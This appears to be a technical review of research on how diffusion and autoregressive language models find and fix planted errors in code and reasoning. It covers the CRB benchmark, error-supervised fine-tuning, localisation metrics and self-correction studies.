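The two definitions agree when the model gives no token a high probability. *Targeted Remasking* gives the example "He felt very purple." LLaDA2.1-mini gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002 and its top alternative, "sad", only 0.12, so either definition would flag "purple". The definitions disagree when the model gives a different token a high probability, as in the earlier example of a minus sign at 0.02 and a percent sign at 0.95. A rule based on the highest probability would not flag that position.

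Error-supervised fine-tuning produces this pattern, so the choice of definition can reverse a comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored three versions of LLaDA-8B under both definitions on 541 HumanEval programs, each with one token replaced. The control, mask-only fine-tuning, used the same additional code but computed the loss only on masked tokens.

| LLaDA-8B version | Gap, token present | Hit@1, token present | Gap, highest probability | Hit@1, highest probability |
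|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.265 | 0.165 | 0.197 | 0.325 |
| Mask-only | 0.402 | 0.152 | 0.219 | 0.460 |
| Error-supervised | 0.777 | 0.608 | 0.117 | 0.153 |

The error-supervised model has the largest gap under one definition and the smallest under the other. At wrong positions, its most probable token has an average probability of 0.866, while the token present has 0.192, so the model confidently predicts a different token. At correct positions the two averages are close, at 0.983 and 0.969, because the most probable token is usually the one present.

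The loop remasks tokens according to the probability of the token present, so that is the right score for judging the loop. However, the last column shows that, without error supervision, the highest probability ranks the error first two to three times as often as the probability of the token present does. If each model could use whichever score suited it better, error supervision would still lead on these programs, but by 0.608 to 0.460 rather than 0.608 to 0.152. Part of the benefit of error supervision is therefore that it makes the probability of the token present more informative.

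The mistake in the first version seems to have been in the written formula, not the computation. That version reported a gap of 0.235 and a Hit@1 of 0.178 for LLaDA-8B over all the one-error programs, and Zhang and colleagues later reproduced both figures from stored outputs using the revised definition.

A third definition is the quality score behind PRISM, which hides the token before scoring it. *NAVIRA* (2026) writes it as

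$$g_i(y) = p(x_i = y_i \mid y\oplus m_i)$$

where y ⊕ mᵢ is the sequence y with its i-th token masked. The network cannot copy a token it does not see, so this value may differ from both of the others. A gap or hit rate therefore means little unless the paper says which probability it used.

### Repair with the location supplied

Hit@K measures finding, and Pass@1 measures finding and fixing together. What is missing is a measure of fixing alone, which needs a test that tells the model where the errors are. For a masked diffusion model this would be simple. The tester masks exactly the wrong tokens, runs one pass to fill them, and runs the program. In the invented example, the model would receive:

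```
total = n * price □ d
return □
```

The pass rate on such inputs estimates the chance of fixing an error once the model has located it. If this rate were 90% while ordinary Pass@1 was 15%, the model would mainly need help finding errors. If both were low, getting better at finding errors would not help much.

The estimate would still be imperfect. The errors a model finds by itself may also be the easiest for it to fix, so a test on all errors could give a lower rate. The ordinary loop also masks some correct tokens, which removes useful context. A second run could mask both the wrong tokens and the correct ones that the loop would have remasked. The difference between the two runs would show how much these false alarms lower the rate of fixes.

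Zhang and colleagues report no such score for CRB. Their nearest equivalent is an experiment on Sudoku grids with some wrong digits. The model could edit only certain cells, which included all the wrong ones and could include correct ones. This narrows the search, but the model still has to choose which of these cells to remask.

Another experiment controlled the number of edits instead of the positions. An adapted version of PRISM had to remask exactly as many tokens as an error-supervised Open-dCoder did in every program and round. After one round, PRISM had repaired 10.7% of programs and the error-supervised model 18.8%. The extra repairs therefore did not come from extra edits. But the two models also used different weights to fill the gaps and had different learning-rate schedules, so better choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

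A third experiment incidentally hints that fixing an error is easier than finding it. To create more plausible errors, Zhang and colleagues masked single tokens in correct function bodies and looked at the top five predictions of the original Open-dCoder. The model's first choice was usually the original token, even though it saw neither the function's signature nor its description. The same model repairs only about 14% of one-error programs after one round. Zhang and colleagues don't give the exact share of first choices, and the result can't replace the missing test, but it suggests that the model can often predict the right token when the wrong one is masked, and that the wrong one is seldom masked during repair.

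Older work on a narrower problem did measure repair with the error's location supplied. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, studied variable misuse, in which a programmer writes the wrong variable name. They planted one such error in a Python function and trained a network to point to both the faulty token and an occurrence of the variable that should replace it. They also compared their network with a graph-based one on repair alone, giving both the error's position. Their network was 7 percentage points more accurate when both used only the program's syntax. The task is easier than CRB's in one respect, because the answer is always a variable already in the function.

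When the network had to find the error itself, Vasic and colleagues scored both localisation and repair. These scores can also be used to calculate the share of located errors that the model repaired. For example, if a model located 50% of the errors, and both located and repaired 40%, it repaired 80% of those it located. A repair counts only if the location is also right, so a program that passes for some other reason does not raise this figure.

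Their network could also point to a "no fault" position, and half of its training programs were correct. The test therefore measures whether a model can tell if a program contains an error, which CRB's localisation scores do not. Every CRB program contains an error, so a model that flags every correct program as faulty would not be penalised on Hit@K.

Fixing an error can still be difficult when the model is given its location. Vasic and colleagues found that a mismatch between training and test programs could lower accuracy by 4% to 14% even when the network received the exact position. In a CRB program with several errors, the result would probably depend on whether the tester masked all of them at once or left the others visible.

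### Do several passes locate errors better than one?

The scores so far use only the loop's first pass, but during generation, changes between passes can also help identify errors. One rule in *Targeted Remasking* remasks a token when its confidence drops sharply from one pass to the next, which suggests that the token no longer fits the text forming around it.

A complete program has no such history. The network gives the same output each time it runs on the same program, so nothing changes until the loop edits something. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the loop for up to four rounds, recorded what happened at each position over the five passes, and ranked the tokens by various features of that record. The test used nine models and 13,446 HumanEval programs with one to five errors.

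| Score used for ranking | Passes | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first pass | 1 | 0.359 | 0.772 | 0.891 |
| Share of rounds in which the token changed | 5 | 0.150 | 0.480 | 0.740 |
| Last round in which it changed | 5 | 0.142 | 0.489 | 0.742 |
| Variance of confidence | 5 | 0.253 | 0.622 | 0.840 |
| Lowest confidence | 5 | 0.296 | 0.708 | 0.893 |
| Slope of confidence | 5 | 0.434 | 0.752 | 0.735 |

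Most features did worse than the first pass alone while using five times the compute, even though Zhang and colleagues ranked the tokens by each feature in whichever direction worked better. The slope was the exception on Hit@1. A rising slope marked a suspicious token, the reverse of the rule in *Targeted Remasking*.

The loop explains the reversal. A wrong token starts with low confidence, so the loop remasks it. The model then fills the gap with a token it assigns a higher probability, which raises the confidence at that position. The rule in *Targeted Remasking* tracks a token that stays in place, whereas the slope tracks a position where the loop has often replaced the token. Among the positions that the slope ranked first, 83% had changed their token.

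The slope mostly reorders tokens that the first pass had already flagged. When Zhang and colleagues ranked only tokens whose first-pass confidence was below the threshold, Hit@1 was 0.439, almost the same as the 0.435 for the unrestricted ranking with the same tie-breaking. The slope's AUROC is low because tokens that the loop never remasked have slopes near zero, which leaves most of the program in no useful order.

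The experiment cannot rule out that other histories would help. The loop changes a token only after its confidence falls to the threshold or below, so the first two features after the baseline in the table are largely coarser versions of confidence. If no token falls that low, the program never changes and has no history to use. Across all four CRB datasets, this happened in 18.3% of programs for the original Open-dCoder but in almost none for Dream-7B.

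What the slope seems to detect is that the model prefers a different token. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first pass already contains this information, as the difference between the two kinds of confidence:

$$\text{margin}_i = \max_v p_\theta(v\mid z)-p_\theta(z_i\mid z)$$

The margin is 0.93 when the minus sign has a probability of 0.02 and the percent sign has 0.95. It is only 0.12 for "purple", which is just as clearly wrong, so the margin would favour errors for which the model gives one replacement a high probability. They recorded only the probability of the token present and have not tested the margin.

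## How well do diffusion language models find and fix planted errors?

Ordinary masked diffusion training never supervises a model's outputs for visible tokens, but those outputs turn out to carry a good deal of information. On CRB programs with one error, LLaDA-8B places the error among its five least confident positions 77% of the time. A random ranking of a 56-token body would manage about 9%. Repair varies much more from model to model. Zhang and colleagues ran three pretrained models on all four CRB datasets and got these pass rates:

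| Model | 1 error, T = 1 | 1 error, T = 4 | 4 errors, T = 1 | 4 errors, T = 4 | 5 errors, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.776 | 0.732 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.644 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.552 | 0.596 | 0.319 | 0.407 | 0.359 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.143 | 0.251 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.074 |

Dream-7B repairs more than three quarters of the one-error programs in a single round, while Open-dCoder repairs one in seven. The models differ in training as well as size. Dream-7B and Open-dCoder were converted from autoregressive Qwen2.5 models, whereas LLaDA-8B was trained as a diffusion model from the start. Three models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

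Pass rates fall more slowly with the number of errors than they would if each fix were independent. If Dream had an independent 0.776 chance of fixing each error, it would repair 36% of programs with four errors, but it repairs 65%. One reason is that CRB counts wrong tokens rather than mistakes. A variable name can take up several tokens, so one wrong name may account for three of the four errors. Some programs are also easier than others, and a model that can fix one error in an easy program can probably fix the rest.

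### What further rounds do

More rounds of remasking help LLaDA-8B and Open-dCoder whether the program has one error or four. Dream-7B loses 4.4 points between one round and four when there is one error, but gains 2.9 points when there are four. Simple bookkeeping explains much of this. Let p be the share of programs that pass after the first round, g the chance that later rounds repair a failing program, and b the chance that they break a working one. The pass rate then changes by

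$$(1-p)\,g - p\,b$$

so further rounds help only if g/b is greater than p/(1 − p). With one error, p/(1 − p) is 0.17 for Open-dCoder, 1.2 for LLaDA-8B and 3.5 for Dream-7B. Dream has few failing programs left to repair and many working ones to break. With four errors its figure drops to 1.9, and the later rounds pay off.

The loop can break a working program because it never receives the test results. It stops early only when every editable token has a confidence above 0.9. With Dream, only one of 9,260 programs with one to five errors met this condition in the first round.

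This calculation doesn't explain every result. On programs that Dream had generated itself, p/(1 − p) was only 1.2 after two rounds, yet the score fell by almost 15 points in the third. Zhang and colleagues give no cause for the drop.

### Why Dream repairs so much with such a poor ranking

Dream-7B ranks the error first in only 9.4% of one-error programs, the lowest share of the three models, yet it repairs the most. The choice of measure partly explains this, because Dream is no longer last when the error only has to rank in the top five. Its Hit@5 is 0.590, compared with 0.509 for Open-dCoder.

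More importantly, the loop compares each token's confidence with a fixed threshold of 0.9 instead of using the ranking. Average confidence in correct tokens cannot exceed 1, so subtracting the confidence gap from 1 gives the highest possible average for wrong tokens. This maximum is 0.42 for Dream, 0.77 for LLaDA-8B and 0.89 for Open-dCoder. Dream's wrong tokens must therefore average well below the threshold, but Open-dCoder's may average only just below it, in which case many are above it and the loop leaves them unchanged.

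Dream also has low confidence in many correct tokens, and the loop remasks those as well. The published scores put a floor under how often this happens. Whenever the loop remasks the error, it also remasks every correct token with a lower confidence. Dream repaired 77.6% of the programs but ranked the error first in only 9.4%, so in at least 68% it must have remasked the error together with at least one correct token. The error was among the five least confident positions in 59.0% of programs. In at least 18.6%, therefore, Dream remasked five or more correct tokens along with the error and still produced a working program. (Both figures assume that a repair requires remasking the error, which is nearly always true.)

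So some of Dream's success comes from rewriting parts of the program that were already right. It is unclear how much, because Zhang and colleagues give the share of tokens remasked only for the 0.5B models. The original Open-dCoder remasks 3.1% of the body in the first round, or fewer than two tokens in a body of 56. Dream's share is almost certainly higher, but this is an inference from averages, and remasking six of 56 tokens would still be far from rewriting the whole function.

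Remasking more freely raises repair scores, at least in a small model. One fine-tuned version of Open-dCoder repaired 11.4% of programs with a remasking threshold of 0.80, 13.7% with 0.90 and 15.3% with 0.95. False alarms do less harm in a strong model because it usually restores the correct tokens it has masked. Comparing Dream with LLaDA-8B at an equal number of edits would show how much of Dream's lead comes from remasking more freely.

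### Training on visible errors

Error-supervised fine-tuning gives the model practice with wrong tokens. For each training text, the procedure first masks tokens at random as usual. It then goes through the tokens that are still visible and replaces each one, with probability α, by a random token from the whole vocabulary. The model has to predict the original token at both the masked and the replaced positions. Let M be the set of masked positions, N the set of replaced ones, L the length of the text and λ the mask ratio. For LLaDA-8B the loss is

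$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{\ell_i}{\lambda}+\frac{w}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\ell_i\right],\qquad \ell_i=-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)$$

with both α and the weight w set to 0.1. The version for Open-dCoder weights the terms differently but has the same structure.

Take the line from the prime function with two masks, and suppose the procedure also replaces `k` with `print`:

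`if n □ print == □ :`

If the network gives `k` a probability of 0.3 and `print` 0.6 at that position, the second term adds 0.1 × −log 0.3, or about 0.12. This term shrinks only if the network gives `k` more probability, most of which has to come from `print`. Training therefore lowers the probability of `print`, which is the token confidence that the loop compares with its threshold.

This loss counts a visible position only if its token has been replaced, so every visible token that enters the loss is wrong. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would have zero confidence in all visible tokens, including the correct ones. In practice, the fine-tuned LLaDA-8B's confidence in correct tokens still averages 0.969, presumably because they never enter the loss, so training doesn't directly lower the model's confidence in them.

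There may be signs of such a drift when α is very high. With α at 0.9, the loop still remasked at least one token in the fourth round for 97% of programs, compared with 58% with α at 0.1. But training on text in which most visible tokens are wrong could also cause the extra remasking by itself.

### The matched comparison

Any fine-tuning on code might improve repair, so Zhang and colleagues trained a control. Mask-only fine-tuning used the same starting model, documents, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, but no replaced tokens. For LLaDA-8B even the random masks were identical. These are the results on programs with one error:

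| Model | Fine-tuning | Hit@1 | Pass@1, T = 1 | Pass@1, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | None | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.263 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | Mask-only | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.243 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | Error-supervised | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.286 |
| LLaDA-8B | None | 0.165 | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| LLaDA-8B | Mask-only | 0.152 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| LLaDA-8B | Error-supervised | 0.608 | 0.725 | 0.623 |

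Each fine-tuned Open-dCoder row is an average of three training runs with different random seeds. The worst error-supervised run beat the best mask-only run on every measure, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The error-supervised model also remasked slightly fewer tokens than the control (2.87% of the body against 2.95%), so its gains did not come from editing more.

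Mask-only training did not improve the small model, and error supervision raised its pass rate over the original by only 4.4 points after one round and 2.3 points after four. The effect was larger on programs with more errors. Averaged over one to five errors, the error-supervised model repaired 22.5% of programs after four rounds, while the original and the control each repaired about 15%.

LLaDA-8B improved much more, although each version comes from a single training run. The Hit@1 column exaggerates the difference between error supervision and mask-only training, because for this model it covers only HumanEval programs, where mask-only training happened not to help. Across all four datasets, Hit@1 was 0.173 without fine-tuning, 0.393 with mask-only training and 0.691 with error supervision. Mask-only training therefore also improves error localisation, but by less than half as much as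 error supervision.

The advantage in the last column shrinks to 1.4 points mainly because of code-formatting marks that the model learned from its training data. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on another collection of code, the error-supervised model led 0.741 to 0.576 after one round and 0.726 to 0.590 after four.

LLaDA-8B learned to mark errors quickly. After 200 training steps on 1,200 documents, its HumanEval Hit@1 was 0.530. That is too little text to learn much about Python. More likely, the model could already predict which token belonged at each position, and the training changed what it output at visible positions.

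Even so, the error-supervised LLaDA-8B is behind Dream-7B, which reaches 0.776 without such training, so the choice of pretrained model can matter more than the fine-tuning.

### Which errors the training helps with

CRB plants wrong operators, wrong identifiers (mostly names of variables and functions) and wrong literals (mostly numbers). Averaging the published LLaDA-8B results over the four datasets shows that error supervision did not help equally with all of them. The table gives pass rates after one round:

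| Error type | No fine-tuning | Mask-only | Error-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.570 | 0.629 | 0.753 |
| Identifier | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.727 |
| Literal | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.694 |

Identifier errors were by far the hardest for the original model, and error supervision more than doubled the share of them that the model repaired. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model worse on literal errors.

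The localisation scores on HumanEval follow a similar pattern. After error supervision, the model ranked a wrong identifier first 80% of the time, but a wrong literal only 36% of the time. This may be because the training errors were random tokens from the whole vocabulary, which usually look so out of place in a line of code that a model can learn to spot them from the neighbouring tokens. A 1 in place of a 0 looks normal, so a model can only tell that it is wrong from what the function is meant to do.

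About a fifth of HumanEval programs still fail after one round with the error-supervised model. Wrong tokens have an average confidence of 0.192, so up to 21% of them could score above 0.9. The remaining failures could therefore nearly all come from errors that the loop never remasked, or nearly all from bad replacements. Only a test that gives the model the error's location would distinguish these cases.

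### Should correct tokens count in the loss?

Since the loss has such an odd minimum, an obvious remedy is to supervise correct visible tokens as well, as some related methods do. ProSeCo, from Schiff and colleagues, computes its correction loss at every position. This makes sense because its correction step predicts the whole draft again and must return the correct tokens unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues added such a term, with a weight of 0.1, when training Open-dCoder. After one round, pass rates were similar, at 0.204 with the term and 0.197 without it. After four rounds, the pass rate had fallen to 0.182 with the term and risen to 0.205 without it.

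The extra term raised the model's confidence in all cases. With the term, the model found nothing to remask in the first round in 53% of one-error programs, compared with 44% without it. The model is certain to fail on those programs, because every CRB program contains an error.

This is weak evidence for leaving correct tokens out. The paired differences at two, three and four rounds were only 1.6 to 2.1 points, and only the one at three rounds would remain significant after correcting for tests at four different numbers of rounds. Each version was trained only once, and nearly all the difference came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The learning-rate schedule mattered more. The main error-supervised model, trained for the same number of steps on a different schedule, reached 0.286 after four rounds.

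The test also favours models that readily flag tokens as errors, because it includes no working programs, which a model should leave untouched. If it did include them, supervising correct tokens might well give better results.

### A test on Sudoku

All of these models had been trained on large amounts of code before fine-tuning. To see whether the effect depends on this pretraining, Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 36,000 Sudoku puzzles. Each grid is a sequence of 81 tokens, each a digit or a mask. The models have about 37 million parameters, less than a tenth of Open-dCoder's size.

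When a tenth of the digits were replaced with wrong ones, the mask-only model was on average about 8 times as confident in correct digits as in wrong ones. The error-supervised model's ratio was more than 10,000, though it fell to about 160 when three tenths of the digits were wrong, as one would expect when much of the evidence is false. The error-supervised model also fully restored more grids in every setting tested.

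The repair half of this experiment is easier than CRB because the editable cells always included every wrong digit. If a tenth of the cells are wrong and 40% of the grid is editable, then a quarter of the editable cells are wrong, and the model cannot damage the other 60% of the grid. The confidence ratios do not depend on this restriction, so they are better evidence.

Errors are also unusually easy to detect in Sudoku, because a wrong digit often repeats another in its row, column or box, while a wrong operator in a program seldom causes such a direct contradiction. The experiment shows that the training can make a model's confidence sensitive to errors without any pretraining on code or text, but the size of the effect on Sudoku doesn't predict its size on programs.

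### Does better repair go with better writing?

If repair and generation depended on the same ability, training that improved one should improve the other. The next table compares them on the same datasets. The repair figures cover one to five errors after four rounds for Open-dCoder, but one error after one round for LLaDA-8B, so they can't be compared across models. The generation figures are pass rates for code written from scratch.

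| Model and dataset | Task | No fine-tuning | Mask-only | Error-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-dCoder, HumanEval+ | Repair | 0.196 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| | Generation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Open-dCoder, MBPP+ | Repair | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.226 |
| | Generation | 0.231 | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval+ | Repair | 0.607 | 0.598 | 0.742 |
| | Generation | 0.280 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| LLaDA-8B, MBPP+ | Repair | 0.521 | 0.589 | 0.710 |
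| | Generation | 0.529 | 0.270 | 0.246 |

Error supervision improves both repair and generation for Open-dCoder on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, the error-supervised model repairs nearly twice as many programs as the original but writes slightly fewer working ones. Results on plain MBPP are similar, with the generation score falling from 0.157 to 0.131. Repair and generation diverge most for LLaDA-8B on HumanEval+, where error supervision raises repair by 13 points but reduces the rate at which the model writes passing functions by about three quarters.

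The mask-only LLaDA-8B, which was fine-tuned without planted errors, lost just as much on HumanEval+, so something in the fine-tuning other than learning to repair made the model worse at writing code. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the small model better at predicting masked tokens in text like the training data and slightly worse at predicting them in the benchmark programs. They consider this shift too small to explain the losses on MBPP by itself.

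The output format may also exaggerate LLaDA-8B's losses. Each model had exactly 128 tokens for its answer, and the original and fine-tuned models end their answers very differently.

Results from Schiff and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from the particular training recipe rather than from fine-tuning or correction training in general. They started from the same LLaDA-8B base model, which scored 34% on HumanEval in their tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 59%, and their correction training then raised it further.

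The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B, which differ only in whether they were trained on planted errors. Training on planted errors raised the repair score by 12.5 points over the mask-only version, averaged across the four datasets. Generation did not change detectably. The two versions scored the same on HumanEval+ and differed by 2.4 points on MBPP+, which is well within chance. A model can therefore become much better at repair without becoming better at generation, and a benchmark of generated code would not have shown the improvement. It is less clear whether generation can improve without repair improving, because developers who report large gains in generation seldom test repair.

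### Correcting errors while writing

The link between the two abilities should be closer when a model can revise its text as it writes. ParallelBench, a set of short list-editing tasks, tests diffusion models under the conditions that lead to mistakes like "She sell". Some tasks have a single right answer, such as copying a list, while others have many, such as shuffling the names in a queue. When shuffling, a model that fills several places at once may put the same person in two of them.

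Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA2.0-mini, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples of these tasks. They then generated answers both with and without remasking. On the four tasks with many right answers, average accuracy was:

| Fine-tuning | Tokens stay fixed | Remasking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Mask-only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Error-supervised | 0.46 | 0.62 |

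The two fine-tuned models score the same when their tokens stay fixed. Remasking raises the error-supervised model's score by 16 points but doesn't improve the other's. This test has no planted errors, so the gain must come from the model revising its own choices.

The original model gained 12 points from remasking with no special training. Mask-only fine-tuning apparently destroyed this ability, and error supervision preserved or rebuilt it. The error-supervised model's lead over the original, 0.62 to 0.56, is therefore a fairer measure of what the new training adds than its lead over the control. But the original did better at replacing one random name in a list, scoring 0.67 to the error-supervised model's 0.37. Each task has only about 100 examples, and each version is again a single training run.

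The results on mathematics point in the same direction but are weaker. A preview version of the same model, fine-tuned on mathematical solutions with error supervision, scored 47.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 44.6% with mask-only training and 44.4% for the original model. The standard errors are around two points, so that difference could be noise. A gain of about five points on the prealgebra problems is less likely to be noise. These models also remasked tokens as they wrote, and there is no run without remasking for comparison, so the improvement could come from better corrections or better first drafts.

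Zhang and colleagues show that training on planted errors can help generation. They did not run CRB on the 16B models, so their results don't show whether the models that wrote better text were also better at fixing errors.

### Newer models

Some diffusion models localise errors well without this fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also measured localisation for Fast-dLLM-v2, a family of models that write text in blocks. On HumanEval programs with one to five errors, the 7B version ranked a wrong token first 62% of the time and the 1.5B version 54%, compared with 10% for Dream-7B and 18% for LLaDA-8B. It is not known why Fast-dLLM-v2 localises errors better, and no CRB repair scores have been published for it.

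LLaDA2.1 would be an especially informative model to test, because its makers trained it to overwrite wrong visible tokens. In Yao's settings, the probability threshold for overwriting is 0.5, so the model should correct many planted errors in one pass.

Yao describes three ways the rule can fail. The doubtful token may still be the model's first choice, so nothing triggers a change. The model may rank a better token first but give it a probability below 0.5. Or it may give a wrong token a high probability and overwrite a correct one. Yao constructed the example sentences for the first two failures and took the third example from the model's answer to a mathematics problem. The examples show that these failures can occur, but not how often.

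Yao compared overwriting and remasking in LLaDA2.1 using scores for generated answers. Given the LLaDA-8B results, those scores are weak evidence of how many planted errors either method would repair.

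## How are finding and fixing separated in models that write left to right?

Researchers separated finding from fixing in autoregressive models before CRB existed, because some early reports of successful self-correction turned out to depend on outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. One version of the test stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, while the other left the model to decide whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

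| Model and dataset | First answer | Two rounds with answer key | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can only rise, and guessing would raise it too. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that randomly picked an option it had not yet tried in each round would fix half its errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

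When GPT-4 tried to correct itself without the answer key, it got 13 fewer of its 200 GSM8K questions right. GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time on GSM8K, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. That is plausible, but a change in accuracy doesn't show whether a model missed the error, looked in the wrong place or replaced one mistake with another.

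### Giving the model the true location

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2, each labelled with its first wrong step. The five tasks include sorting words, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order (called Dyck languages). For four tasks, at least three people checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

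One solution sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step counts as the error because it leaves out "hypochlorite", but the last step lists all four words in the right order. A test that checks only final answers would therefore miss this error.

To measure how well models find errors, Tyen and colleagues asked them to name the first wrong step in a solution or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 39.8% of the time when it named the step after reading the whole solution and 52.9% when it judged each step separately.

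The test of fixing gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error in one of its own solutions. The procedure kept the steps before the error and sampled a new version of the wrong step, with up to eight tries to get a different one. The model then wrote the remaining steps again. A control test used the same procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

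| Task | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Dyck languages | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing the error's location multiplied the success rate by between 1.7 and 3.5, which is good evidence that poor localisation was holding the model back. Most wrong answers still stayed wrong on every task, so "can correct them" is generous. But these failures don't show that the model was unable to fix the faulty steps, because the procedure never told PaLM 2 that it had made a mistake, and the model could go wrong again in a later step.

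Backtracking from the true location also turned up to 11% of originally right answers into wrong ones, depending on the task. Tyen and colleagues mixed true and false locations and estimated that, on most tasks, the gains outweighed these losses once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct, which is higher than GPT-4's overall score for locating errors.

### What newer models can find

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, have since passed that level. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake. These are the percentages of solutions for which the model gave the right location:

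| Model | Dyck languages | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The average across tasks rises from 40% for GPT-4 to 84% for OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a recent model. The claim that "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors" is therefore out of date for tasks like these. Reasoning training does not explain all of the improvement, since the two Qwen3 versions differ greatly on word sorting but hardly at all on arithmetic or shuffled objects.

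On arithmetic, the labels may be limiting the scores. Four reasoning models score between 90% and 91.5%. Of the 300 arithmetic solutions, 255 have a wrong answer but only 238 have a labelled mistake, so at least 17 reach a wrong answer with no step marked as wrong. Some of those answers may just have been badly formatted. If the annotators missed an error in the others, a model that found it would be marked wrong.

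Von Recum and colleagues take the results as a sign that reasoning models can reflect on their own errors. But PaLM 2 wrote these solutions, so the errors were not the reasoning models' own. A capable model can also solve such short puzzles itself and look for the first step that differs from its own solution. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that tells the model not to re-solve the problem, though the model may do so anyway.

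Comparing against a fresh solution is harder when the text is a long record of an agent using tools. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge the steps in such records. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the best model tested, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that early mistakes cause later ones, which hides the root cause. The gap could also arise because finding a first error in the second step, for example, requires judging two steps correctly. If these judgments were independent, the model would succeed 0.816² of the time, or 67%.

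Tyen and colleagues had also found that models raised more false alarms on solutions without a mistake when they judged every step separately.

*CatchBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the decisive wrong step in failed agent runs. GPT-5.5 identified it in 45.2% of the runs, and in repeated evaluations GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The best method that used only the structure of the run reached 21.1%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of the evidence may have been cut off. Still, frontier models that get nearly perfect scores on short puzzles miss about half of these errors.

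### The same error in a different place

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it alone. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this by putting the same error in one of two places. For an external error, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer. For an internal error, the user's message contains only the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. In both cases, the score is the share of replies whose final answer Gemini 2.5 Flash judges correct.

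Tsui built three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems. GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 mathematical solutions in which language models had made genuine mistakes.

Let A_int be a model's accuracy on internal errors and A_ext its accuracy on the same errors when they are external. The blind spot is

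$$B = 1-\frac{A_{\text{int}}}{A_{\text{ext}}}$$

or zero if A_ext is zero. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer for 65.2% of external errors but only 1.9% of internal ones. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971, so it lost 97% of its accuracy when the error was in its own reply.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after an internal error reduced it by 89.3%. The average accuracies show how large these effects are:

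| Dataset | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" | External error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 0.499 | 0.957 | 0.910 |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.183 | 0.796 | 0.881 |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.200 | 0.504 | 0.620 |

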